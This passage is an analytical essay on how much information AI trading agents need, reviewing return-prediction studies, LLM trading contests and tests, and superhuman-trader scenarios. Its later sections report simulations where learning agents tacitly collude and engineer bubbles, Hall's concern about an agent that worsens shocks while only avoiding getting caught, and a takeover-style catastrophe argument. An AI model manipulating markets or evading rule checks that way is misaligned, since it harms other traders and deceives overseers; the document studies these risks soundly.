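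The order-flow models described earlier predict price changes over the next second from orders alone, without information on the company or who is trading. Over days or weeks, though, a trader may need to know who has to buy or sell, and why. For example, a mutual fund whose investors are withdrawing money must sell shares even if its managers think the shares are cheap. To anticipate those sales, a trader needs to know what the fund owns and why its investors are leaving.

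*Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) argues that whether a small disturbance grows into a large movement depends on the internal state of the market, including how many offers are available, how much traders have borrowed, what they hold and what risks their rules allow. An order book shows only some of the available offers. The rest of this information is outside the exchange, in loan agreements, regulatory filings and the minds of fund managers. Studying other traders can therefore be a form of wide-information trading.

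Studying other traders is still a much smaller task than modeling the whole world. If a hedge fund with a large holding of tin can't repay its lenders, it may have to sell, and the price can fall while mines and factories carry on as usual. A trader has to know about the fund's debts to see this coming, but doesn't need to know what people use tin for.

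## Whether more input helps AI systems that trade

A person has time to study only a few mines, companies or indebted funds, while software can take in thousands of figures about every listed share. AI trading systems are therefore a more direct test of whether extra input increases trading profits. But "more input" can mean either new facts or more combinations of the same facts, and the best-known argument for bigger forecasting models is about combinations.

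### Twelve thousand predictors from fifteen variables

Statistics textbooks warn against models with more adjustable numbers than observations, because such a model can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that forecasters of the stock market should ignore this warning. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a trading strategy's expected performance keeps improving as predictors multiply beyond the number of observations. They then tested the idea on the American market from 1926 to 2020:

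1. They started with 15 monthly figures, such as inflation, interest rates, the ratio of dividends to share prices and last month's market return.
2. They multiplied each figure by a random number, added up the results and took the sine of the total. This gave one predictor. They repeated the step with new random numbers to get up to 12,000 predictors.
3. They fitted the predictors to the market's returns over the previous 12 months.
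4. They forecast the next month's return, and held more of the market when the forecast was higher.
5. They moved forward a month and fitted the model again.

The most complex strategies had Sharpe ratios up to 0.47 higher than holding the market, a gain larger than the market's long-run ratio of about 0.4. They also cut their holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions.

A simplified example shows why thousands of predictors need not ruin a forecast. Suppose the training data is a single month, in which the market returned 2% and every predictor equaled 1. A model with one predictor gives it a weight of 2%. With 10,000 predictors, many sets of weights fit the month exactly, and the usual method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each predictor a weight of 0.0002%. If a later month has the same conditions, both models forecast 2%. If conditions are so different that each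 predictor is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the small model forecasts either 2% or −2%. In the large model, the predictors' contributions mostly cancel, so a typical forecast is only about 0.02% away from zero. The model with 10,000 predictors therefore forecasts a large return or loss only when conditions resemble those in its training data.

The worst case is having about as many predictors as observations. Only one set of weights then fits the data exactly, and those weights are often very large.

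Most of the models had larger squared errors than a naive forecast, yet the strategies based on them made money. This can happen if forecasts have the right sign but are ten times too large. The excess size raises the squared error, but a trader can correct for it by betting less on each forecast.

The 12,000 predictors add no information to the original 15 variables, so the experiment tests how well a model uses narrow information. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advises forecasters to use the largest model they can compute and to include every plausibly relevant variable, but warns that the result is "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

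### Momentum in disguise

Twelve months of data are very unlikely to be enough to learn how inflation or dividends predict returns, since most such variables barely change in a year. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model did not learn these relationships.

When predictors far outnumber observations, the forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 past returns. Past months get more weight if their conditions resemble the current month's. With so many random predictors, the similarity of two months is roughly

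$$\text{similarity} = e^{-2d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between their values of the 15 original variables. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. Because the variables change slowly, last month is usually the most similar to this one, so the model puts the most weight on the latest returns. Buying after recent gains is an old strategy called *momentum*. In turbulent times the variables move further each month, which reduces the similarities and makes the strategy hold less of the market. This would explain why it sold before recessions without foreseeing them.

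Nagel tested this explanation in three ways. He built a simple rule that gives steadily declining weights to the past 12 returns and trades less when the variables are volatile. It did about as well as the 12,000 predictors and accounted for most of their alpha. He then altered the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses, and the model kept following momentum and lost money. Finally, he removed most of the predictive content from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement and shifts in volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same alpha as before.

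The result on altered returns is especially hard to explain if the model learned from its data, because it should then at least have stopped betting on momentum. Nagel accepts that the method could work with a long enough record, because it could then search decades of history for months that resembled the present.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity, which can be much lower. They also respond to Buncic, who found that the advantage of large models disappears if one averages the forecasts from many random sets of predictors before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud argue that an average of many small models is in effect a large model.

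Another dispute concerns the *intercept*, a constant that lets a model forecast the average return when its predictors give no useful signal. The original model had no intercept. According to the Korean seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Buncic found that simpler models did better with one, and Kelly and Malamud replied that leaving it out stops the model from merely learning momentum. Critics suspect the original model of following momentum as well.

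Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, added an intercept and found that the large models failed to beat a forecast equal to the average past return with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. They also proved that if the predictors contain no information, the best way to fit a large model is to shrink all its weights to zero, which leaves only the average. A model with 1,000 predictors and very heavy shrinkage is then simpler in practice than one with 15 predictors and no shrinkage. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real variables with randomly resampled ones, the forecasts were not significantly worse.

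This supports Nagel's view that the model extracted little or nothing from the variables, though forecasting a single market's monthly return is an unusually hard test. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns. Kelly's slides show that larger models also do better in bonds, commodities and currencies, but momentum has worked in those markets too, so it could explain those results.

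### Using data on other stocks

Models of individual shares have much more data to learn from, because each month provides thousands of returns instead of one. Kelly's slides describe a model of American shares from 1963 to 2021 that starts with 130 characteristics of each company, such as its size and profitability, and combines them in thousands of ways. According to the slides, its out-of-sample performance was roughly double that of standard models.

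Models like this usually set a share's weight in the portfolio using only that company's own characteristics. Kelly, Kuznetsov, Malamud and Xu removed this restriction in *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* by using a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer processes each word of a text using the other words as context, and their model likewise uses other companies' characteristics when it sets each share's weight.

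Suppose a model covers two chipmakers and a supermarket. For the first chipmaker, it might put a weight of 0.60 on that company's own figures, 0.35 on the other chipmaker's and 0.05 on the supermarket's. If their scores for profit growth are 0, 2 and −1, the first chipmaker's combined score is 0 + 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The other chipmaker's growth therefore raises the first one's score. The model learns these weights from past data, so nobody has to specify which companies are alike.

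Kelly and his co-authors found that the transformer had much smaller *pricing errors* (average returns that a model fails to explain) than earlier machine-learning models. They credit this partly to sharing information across stocks and partly to combining that information more flexibly. This is better evidence for wider input than the 12,000 predictors, because each forecast draws on facts about other companies. But these facts were already in the dataset, and they are the same few kinds of figures for every company. Lower pricing errors also don't guarantee a profit after costs, especially in small stocks that are expensive to trade.

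DeHaan, Lee, Liu and Noh tested the value of public information in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025). They trained an "AI analyst" on public data and let it adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds each quarter from 1990 to 2020. The real managers earned about $2.8 million of alpha per quarter on average, and the AI analyst's changes would have added about $17.1 million. It would have beaten 93% of the managers over the whole period.

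The managers could have looked up the same facts, so the AI analyst's edge came from using them better. It also used methods that nobody had in 1990. If many investors had used those methods then, competition would have removed much of the profit.

### Language models with money to trade

A *language-model agent* for trading is a program that regularly sends prices, account details and sometimes news to a language model, and turns the replies into orders. The best-known contest between such agents is Alpha Arena, run by the company nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost the most.

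The second season moved to American shares and ran several sets of rules at once. A model from xAI, later named Grok 4.20, won with an average gain of about 12% in two weeks.

These results are very weak evidence of which model trades best. Suppose six traders guess at random, and the typical swing in each account is 100% a year, which is modest for cryptocurrency bets made with borrowed money. Over 17 days the typical swing is 100% × √(17/365), or about 22%. If their results are independent, the best of the six will gain about 27% on average before costs, more than Qwen3 Max did. The six models' average loss of 28% is harder to explain by bad luck alone, and suggests that they traded too much or took too much risk.

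Skill is also slow to show itself. The *t-statistic* of a trading record measures how far it is from what luck would produce, and researchers usually want a value of at least 2. It is roughly

$$t = \text{information ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}.$$

A trader with a true information ratio of 1, which is excellent for a fund, needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and a trader with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Over 17 days, the expected t-statistic for the trader with a ratio of 1 is about 0.2, and that trader has roughly a 41% chance of finishing behind the benchmark.

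### Exposure and alpha in longer tests

Wang's test also measured what agents earn without the false edge that evening headlines can create. It consisted of 91 runs with six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. None was among the strongest available in late 2026. Every fifth trading day, the agents received price indicators and up to three recent headlines for each of 56 large American companies, and could hold shares in up to ten of them. They traded through the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026.

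No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that just includes zero. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common styles of stock accounted for 78% of the return. Replacing each trade with one in a random share from the same industry on the same day gave similar results. In 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple rule that followed price trends made 67% that year, more than any agent.

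Even these longer runs cannot rule out a small edge. The alpha of a single run had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so it would have needed to exceed about 14% to be significant. At that level of noise, one agent would need about 52 years to demonstrate a true alpha of 2%. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

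Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested stronger models on the 300 large Chinese shares in the CSI 300 index, from January 2024 to April 2026. They replaced company names and dates with codes to stop the models from trading on memory. When they asked ten models to identify the hidden shares and dates, none succeeded more than 1.5% of the time. The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

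| System | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | Alpha from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small trained model | 86.6% | 7.4% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 24.5% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 24.6% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 26.7% | 0.2% |
| CSI 300 index | 36.9% | Not reported | None by definition |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 49.7% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 45.5% | −77.8% |

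Five of the ten language models beat the index, but nine had negative alpha. All ten gained from exposure to investment styles that happened to do well. The four with the worst alpha also traded far more than the other six.

The best trained model, a neural network that learned from nine price and volume measures over earlier years, matched the best language model's return with a much smaller fall in value along the way. Two of the eight trained models in Zhu and colleagues' main results trailed the index. The trained models also had no published alpha, so their returns may come from exposure too. Still, a language model's general knowledge gave it no visible advantage over a small model trained for the task.

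AI agents did worse in production. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two systems that their company ran. In the first, 3,505 users gave agents real cryptocurrency to trade in 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days. The median account ended with 49% of its money, partly because every trade cost 2.3%. The second system had about 100 agents active at a time, trading at live prices but mostly with simulated money. Only 15% of its agents made a profit over one week in August 2026, compared with 53% of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Even without fees, the agents in this system would have lost $148,000 by late July.

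In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a simulated account gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They designed the system to use a language model's views on company news and the economy, but throughout this period it ran on fixed backup rules, which bought about ten stocks with strong recent gains. The gain therefore did not come from a language model's decisions. The account also fell by as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

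### What happened when the input changed

To measure what an agent's information was worth, a study has to have the same agent trade with more input and with less, because comparing the agent with the market doesn't show this. Several of these studies did so. The table shows the effect of the wider input, and positive numbers mean it helped. The ranges are 95% intervals, given where the study reported one.

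| Wider input | Compared with | Effect, in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about each company | No headlines | 0.3 (−2.7 to 3.4) | Wang |
| Headlines about the right company | Another company's headlines | 2.2 (−1.1 to 5.3) | Wang |
| Six headlines per share | Three headlines | −1.3 (−12.7 to 7.0) | Wang |
| 770,000 tokens of extra text and data | Normal input | −0.5 (−2.9 to 1.8) | Barton and colleagues |
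| Tools to look up any share's price data | A fixed table of candidates | 1.9 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Real company names and dates | Codes | −0.3 | Zhu and colleagues |

The first two rows come from 18 pairs of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents earned about as much without headlines as with them, but the interval is wide enough to include a benefit from headlines of three points per test period, which would be valuable. Headlines seemed to reduce the agents' worst five-day losses slightly, by 0.8 points. Another company's headlines reduced these losses about as much as the right ones, so the agents may have become more cautious without understanding the news any better.

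The clearest gain came from wider access to price data. Across a series of two-month tests, one model, Step-3.5-Flash, had a median loss of 1.8% when it could look up any share and 3.8% when it had to choose from a prepared table. Seeing company names did not improve its results, but it did change how the model explained its trades. It justified purchases with stories about well-known brands, even though it had received only prices, whereas when codes replaced the names it mentioned only figures such as recent returns and volatility. With no price data, the model kept its cash if the names were hidden, but if it could see them it still traded and lost a little money.

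Extra input affects what agents trade. In Wang's test, all five actively trading models preferred shares with good news, but the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. Barton and colleagues' agents saw a list of nine cryptocurrencies with large recent moves or high trading volume. They made 46.5% of their purchases and short sales from this list, about five times as many as random choice would give, but these choices earned nothing extra. A currency that made the list by ranking third among the day's gainers was 1.75 times as likely to be traded as one that just missed it.

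Jia and colleagues later replayed their system with Claude Haiku 4.5 supplying the reports on companies and the economy. They compared three versions, one without a language model, and the simulated returns ranged from 55.5% to 58.7%. In the version where the model controlled the cash reserve, it recommended close to 5% every day, and a fixed 5% reserve gave a similar return. The replay's returns were much higher than the real account's, so only the comparison between versions is of much use.

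In the one direct comparison, a stronger model chose no better than two cheaper ones given the same input. Barton and colleagues gave 416 recorded situations to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and to two models from Alibaba's cheaper Qwen3.7 family. The quality of their choices differed by about one basis point, and all three chose about as well as chance. Claude Fable 5 was much more consistent when given the same situation repeatedly, but cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model. The situations came from seven days in cryptocurrency markets, where many prices have little to do with the outside world, so the result may not apply to company shares.

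Text may still be useful for trading, despite the agents' poor results. In the "pure news" study discussed earlier, Didisheim and colleagues found that news predicted returns for months. Their method learned from past returns which kinds of news mattered, while Wang's agents relied on a language model's general ability to tell good news from bad. Their study also covered thousands of companies, many of them small, whereas Wang's 56 companies are among the most closely followed in the world.

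### An experiment that could isolate the value of wider input

A contest between different agents can't measure the value of information, because the agents differ in too many ways at once. A better experiment would build four versions of one system:

| | Without outside news and data | With outside news and data |
|---|---|---|
| Without order-book data | Prices only | Prices and outside information |
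| With order-book data | Prices and orders | Everything |

This design would show how much each kind of input helps alone and whether the two help more together. It would also need a control version that receives the same amount of news about the wrong companies, as in Wang's test, because a longer prompt can change a model's behavior regardless of its content. Each version should get the same training on past returns. Otherwise the experiment might only show that a language model can't use an order book without such training.

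The systems should then forecast future dates, receiving each news item when it is published. This rules out memory of the outcome. Running all the versions at the same time also removes most of the luck they share. Barton and colleagues found that the same trading instructions, run 15 minutes apart, could gain $21 in one run and lose $88 in the other.

Forecasts for every share provide much more evidence than profits from a few trades, so they could show in a year whether more input helps, which would take decades to settle from one account's profits. Suppose the systems forecast 3,000 shares a day, and the returns are related closely enough to count as only 300 independent results. Chance then typically moves one day's correlation between forecasts and returns by about 0.06. After 250 trading days, the error in the average is below 0.004, small enough to detect a correlation of 0.01. The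 difference between two versions should be even easier to measure, because they share most of their input and so make many of the same mistakes.

The forecasts should cover horizons from a second to a year, because order-book data would probably be most useful over the shortest horizons and company news over the longest. They should also cover small companies separately, since their prices seem to respond more slowly to news. The last step would be to convert the forecasts into simulated trades of different sizes and subtract market impact and the cost of the data.

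## Which pattern a superhuman trading agent would follow

No trading system has yet been shown to forecast better than every human trader and firm, so no experiment can directly show what information a superhuman one would gather. But it would face many of the same limits on profit as today's traders, and those limits give a partial answer.

### Reasons to learn about everything

A chess program that wins every game has nothing left to gain from more knowledge. Profit has no such maximum, so a trader can gain from another fact whenever it earns more than it costs, and cheap processing lowers that cost. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, the hundredth source of information about a share added only about $50 of profit per round of trading. That could pay for a lot of computing, though not for much of an analyst's time.

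An AI agent could also search for sources that are useful only in combination. A thousand sources make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far more than human researchers could examine.

Wide knowledge also helps a trader notice when a pattern is about to end. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) describes a trading system that learns from data from decades of falling interest rates. Bond prices rise when rates fall, so the system may simply learn to hold long-term bonds, and lose money when rates start to rise. Brunnermeier uses the example to show how a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. The example also supports the case for wide knowledge, because a system that knew why rates had been falling would have a better chance of seeing when they might stop.

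In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines a superhuman trading agent called Val. Val is a neural network that has learned from all past price changes and all readable data about companies and the economy. If Val outperforms people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave the market. Hall saw this happen with trading on economic announcements. Early in his career, traders raced to interpret the American jobs figures and place orders by hand, but no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

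A successful agent also tends to need wider information. As its capital grows, the small niches where it started can't absorb it all, so the agent has to look for profit elsewhere.

### Reasons to stay narrow

Testing more sources of information produces more false positives, however much computing power an agent has. Suppose an agent tests 499,500 pairs of worthless sources and keeps any pair whose results would arise by chance only 1% of the time. It will keep about 5,000 of them. Rejecting those pairs takes more market history, which extra computing can't supply.

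Intelligence also can't make a signal travel from Chicago to New York and back in less than 8 milliseconds. In a race to trade on an out-of-date quote, an agent that understands the whole economy loses to a simple program with a faster connection. If computing power is limited, the agent faces the same choice between breadth and depth as a human investor, for whom studying one thing deeply can bring increasing returns.

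A trader's profit also depends on how much uninformed trading there is. Kyle's insider makes $10,000 per round and already knows exactly what the share is worth, so more facts about the company would not raise that profit. If half of the uninformed trading disappeared, the profit would fall to $5,000. Brunnermeier thinks such a loss of trading is possible, because AI agents may learn to anticipate people much better than people can anticipate them. Less sophisticated traders might then withdraw or move to exchanges that exclude AI, leaving a superhuman trader with less uninformed trading to profit from.

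Equally able rivals would reduce it further. If a hundred traders all know the share's exact value, each would earn about $20 per round under Kyle's equations. This matters especially for AI because a developer can sell the same model to a hundred funds. Hall expects trading systems to become more alike once firms agree on the best design and every system can read all the available data. Data that everyone can read would then earn traders very little, and an edge would have to come from private data, speed or a better method.

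Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, suggests that AI might trade on a narrow range of information while people bring in wider information. He is studying markets in which people have outside information that algorithms lack, but AI agents are better at learning from prices. The agents could then profit from what people know by watching what people buy. But the research is unfinished, and it is only an assumption that people have information the agents lack. A superhuman agent with access to the same documents and sensors might soon obtain that information too.

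Learning from prices could also become harder. Brunnermeier argues that traders can extract information from a price only if they understand how others' knowledge gets into it. AI agents may be as hard for each other to interpret as they are for people. If so, they would learn less from order flow as more of them traded, and facts from outside the market would become more valuable.

Trading firms' practices are evidence for the narrow pattern. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, of firms that trade their own money. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression. The inputs were measures such as the balance of the order book, recent trends and volatility, with no information about companies or the economy. The survey is at least two years old and covers firms that mostly trade fast, so it is weak evidence about what a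 much more capable system would do.

### How far ahead more intelligence helps

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. They mainly compare this to weather forecasting, where advanced models predict the next few days much better than simple rules do, but the advantage shrinks with time until nobody can do better than a seasonal average.

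This is because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings. If markets behave like this, a superhuman agent would forecast somewhat further ahead than its rivals, but not years further.

Barak and Edelman classify choosing shares for the coming week as a short-term task, the kind at which they expect AI to excel, and planning a company's strategy for the next decade as a long-term one. They also argue that learning gets harder when a system has to wait longer for results. In trading, for example, 30 years of records contain about 7,500 trading days but only 30 separate years.

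Their argument doesn't rule out a long-range edge, because a trader doesn't have to forecast everything. Some things are fairly predictable far in advance. A tin mine takes years to build, so a trader who counts the mines under construction knows something about future supply. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage.

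A trader can also profit from a forecast that is only slightly better than other people's. A one-year forecast needs only about 40% of a one-day forecast's correlation with price changes to earn as much in dollars, according to the earlier capacity calculation. And the agent can revise its forecast every day instead of waiting a year to learn whether it was right.

Barak and Edelman support their view with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, though the executives earned three times as much. This is the weakest part of their case, because companies choose their leaders partly for experience and contacts, while medical schools select for exam results. We can therefore learn little from the scores about how much intelligence helps with planning.

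### A slow model that designs fast ones

An agent that wants both width and speed can divide the work. A large model that takes a second to respond is 100,000 times too slow for a race that firms win by 10 microseconds. But it can design and adjust a simple program that responds in time:

1. The large model studies years of orders, news and past trades, with no need to hurry.
2. It turns what it finds into a short rule. For example, a market maker's program might center its quotes on the microprice and withdraw an offer when the future rises by more than a set amount.
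3. The fast program applies the rule to each new order, without consulting the large model.
4. The large model reviews the results and changes the settings. It might tell the program to quote 5 basis points either side of the microprice on a normal day, and 15 just before a jobs report.

As Hall understands it, firms already use deep learning to find new signals and then trade on them with more predictable algorithms. He considers this less dangerous than letting a neural network trade directly. The fast algorithm still runs unsupervised between reviews, so it needs built-in loss limits and a way for people to switch it off.

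This design makes it harder to classify a trader as wide or narrow. The program that places the order may use six numbers, while the model that chose them may have read about the whole economy. But the large model could also find a good rule by studying only order books.

### Three agents with different amounts of money

How much a superhuman agent needs to know depends heavily on how much money it has and what it is allowed to do with that money. Suppose three equally intelligent agents each want to earn 20% in a year. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of a 10-basis-point edge in a share with $1 billion of daily trading, where the best order earns about $370.

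| | $1 million, one exchange | $1 billion, all liquid markets | $1 trillion, no limit on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit needed | $200,000 | $200 million | $200 billion |
| Cost of a $200,000 data subscription, as a share of capital | 20% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| Trades needed per day | 2 | 2,200 | 2.2 million |

The $1 million agent can reach its target with one modest pattern in one order book. Like a high-frequency trader, it needs to know the exchange's rules, how orders move prices and the dates of events such as dividends. It can't afford its own microwave link, so it should avoid trades that depend on being the fastest.

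The agent could also read free news about small companies, whose share prices seem to adjust more slowly. But it could put very little money into each one. If traders exchange $1 million of a company's shares in a day and the price typically moves 4%, an edge of 0.5% earns at most about $12 per trade. The agent would need around 70 such trades a day. So the $1 million agent could read widely, but it doesn't need to.

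The $1 billion agent must find either thousands of small opportunities a day or fewer large ones. It could run one order-flow model across many markets, or a specialized model for each market, like the teams of a multi-manager fund. Outside data is now cheap relative to capital, so the agent would probably buy a lot of it. Still, Renaissance's Medallion fund has earned exceptional returns on about ten times as much money, mainly from patterns in prices.

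A group of specialized models can cover a wide range of information without any one of them covering all of it. Brunnermeier describes how people do this through *collective understanding*, in which each member understands one part and has good reason to trust the others with the rest. The $1 billion agent could get its breadth this way, without containing a single model of the world.

The $1 trillion agent can't reach its target through trading skill alone. The $200 billion it needs is about 1.7 times what non-bank trading firms earned in 2025 from market making and from trading and investing their own capital. Holding shares would earn it only a normal return. To do much better, it would probably have to create something valuable instead of looking for mistakes in prices.

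For example, suppose it discovers a cheaper way to refine tin. It could sell tin short and profit once when the price fell, or it could own a refinery and profit from lower costs on every tonne for years. An agent that cares only about money might therefore found companies and treat trading as a sideline. It would then need to know about engineering, customers, employees, law and how governments react to an investor that large. It could hire people or use other AI systems for much of this, but it would need to understand enough to choose them well.

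The agents' goals matter as well as their size. If the $1 million agent's owner wants the highest percentage return, the agent can pay out its profits and stay in its niche, as Medallion does. If the owner wants as many dollars as possible, the agent will eventually outgrow the niche.

### Learning to collude

So far the agents have mostly tried to predict prices, but a trader can also profit by influencing them, which doesn't necessarily require much knowledge. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that very simple programs can learn to limit competition among themselves.

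Competing traders can gain from this. In the example based on Kyle's model, ten traders who know a share's exact value make about $575 each. If together they traded only as much as a single insider would, they would make $1,000 each. But any one of them could earn more for a while by trading more heavily than the rest.

Dou and colleagues simulated a market based on Kyle's, with a new asset in every round. It also included investors who ignore news and buy more as the price falls. The informed traders were programs that used *Q-learning*, a basic form of learning by trial and error:

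1. Each program sees three numbers: the last asset's price, the last asset's true value and the new asset's true value.
2. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every possible situation.
3. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. These experiments become rarer over time.
4. After each round it updates the estimate for the order it placed:

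$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience, $\rho$ is the weight on future profits, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate for the next situation.

The programs couldn't communicate, and they had no information about who else was trading. They still found two ways to earn more than traders should when competing with each other.

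When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the last price roughly reflected how heavily the informed programs had traded. The programs learned to place small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. After a stronger move, they all traded heavily, which acted as a punishment by lowering everyone's profit. They learned this through chance experiments, in which small orders were profitable after a moderate price move. Small orders then led to further moderate moves, which kept the pattern going.

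When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which gave bad luck a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose a large order makes either $60 or a loss of $40, with equal probability, while a small order reliably makes $8. The large order is better because it makes $10 on average. But if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the program ignores future rounds, one loss cuts its estimate for the large order from $10 to $5. The program then switches to the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate usually stays too low. A lucky gain raises the estimate to $15, but the program keeps using the large order, so later results correct the error.

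Dou and colleagues call these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and trading more expensive for others. Goldstein reports that collusion appeared at low and high levels of random trading but not in between.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was none. The objection to the word is fair, especially for programs that merely learned badly, but the harm to other traders is the same whatever the behavior is called. Dou and colleagues concede that some earlier researchers might not count bad learning as collusion.

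A superhuman agent would probably not make the learning mistake for long, because it could work out that the large order was better. It might compete harder than the simple programs in markets with heavy random trading. It would have more reason to cooperate where prices reveal what rivals are doing, particularly if it had few rivals and expected to trade against them for a long time.

The programs needed no model of the world, but the simulation gave them each asset's true value. In a real market, finding that value is the hard part, and it may take a great deal of outside information. The result therefore shows that strategic behavior can be simple, not that knowledge of companies is unnecessary. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets because the programs can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But that doesn't make the simulated market realistic,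 and real rivals change their methods far more than the simulated ones did.

### Creating the price movement

Agents that plan ahead can do more than hold back their orders. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which such agents learned to create bubbles and profit from them, in a market that included trend followers, who buy because a price has risen.

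In a hypothetical example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $102. The agents buy together and push the price to $104. Trend followers notice the rise and buy, pushing the price to $108. The agents sell to them before the price falls back to $102. They can do the reverse after bad news.

This plan is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $108, every agent has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if no large bubble forms, the others have no good way to punish an agent that didn't do its part. The planning agents still learned to coordinate when trend following was strong, again without communicating. According to Goldstein, the simpler programs did not. The planners had to anticipate how their orders would affect later prices, but they needed no information about what any company made.

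Hall worries about a similar trader, which he calls Flo, that studies other traders instead of companies. Flo might learn that it makes most of its money in unstable markets, which would give it a reason to make a shock worse. This could remain hidden on normal days. Hall suggests training such systems to follow the market's rule book, and testing whether they respect the rules or only avoid getting caught.

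Other kinds of influence do require knowledge of the outside world. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Great Stock Exchange Fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. The London market rallied before the hoax was exposed, and a court convicted several people of conspiracy. The conspirators needed some understanding of why Napoleon's death would matter to investors and what kind of messenger they would believe. Danielsson's modern parallel is a convincing fake video with news that a bank is failing.

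Other versions are legal. Some short sellers investigate a company, bet against it and then publish what they found. A superhuman agent could be very good at this because it could read every document the company had ever released. It would need to know a lot about that company but still little about the rest of the world.

### Whether a trading system could transform the world

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a trading firm could produce an AI system that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One argument for taking this possibility seriously is that profit gives the firm a clear measure of success for training, and the firm can limit ordinary losses by limiting how much money the system controls. It might therefore keep making the system more capable without ever finding safety research worth the expense, and the first failure it couldn't contain might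 be a catastrophe.

The main objection is that trading by itself doesn't have effects on that scale, because making prices accurate a little sooner won't transform the economy. The scenario seems to require a system with near-total knowledge and a firm that badly misjudges what it has built, and neither is likely.

This objection is convincing for systems that stay narrow. A program that reads only order books could become the best trader in the world without being able to build a factory or deceive a person. The danger would come from a system that became broadly capable because that improved its trading, or from one whose owners let it use its profits for other things. In either case, a cap on trading losses would offer little protection, because the system could do harm in ways other than losing money.

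### Knowledge, permitted actions and goals

Arguments about trading agents often treat three things as one: how much an agent knows, what it may do, and how far ahead its goals reach. They can vary separately, as these examples show:

| System | What it knows about | What it may do | How far ahead it aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency arbitrage program | A few prices | Trade | Less than a second |
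| Language model choosing shares from headlines | Many subjects | Trade | One day |
| Planning agents in the bubble simulations | One simulated market | Trade | Many rounds |
| Agent that founds companies | Many subjects | Almost anything legal | Years |

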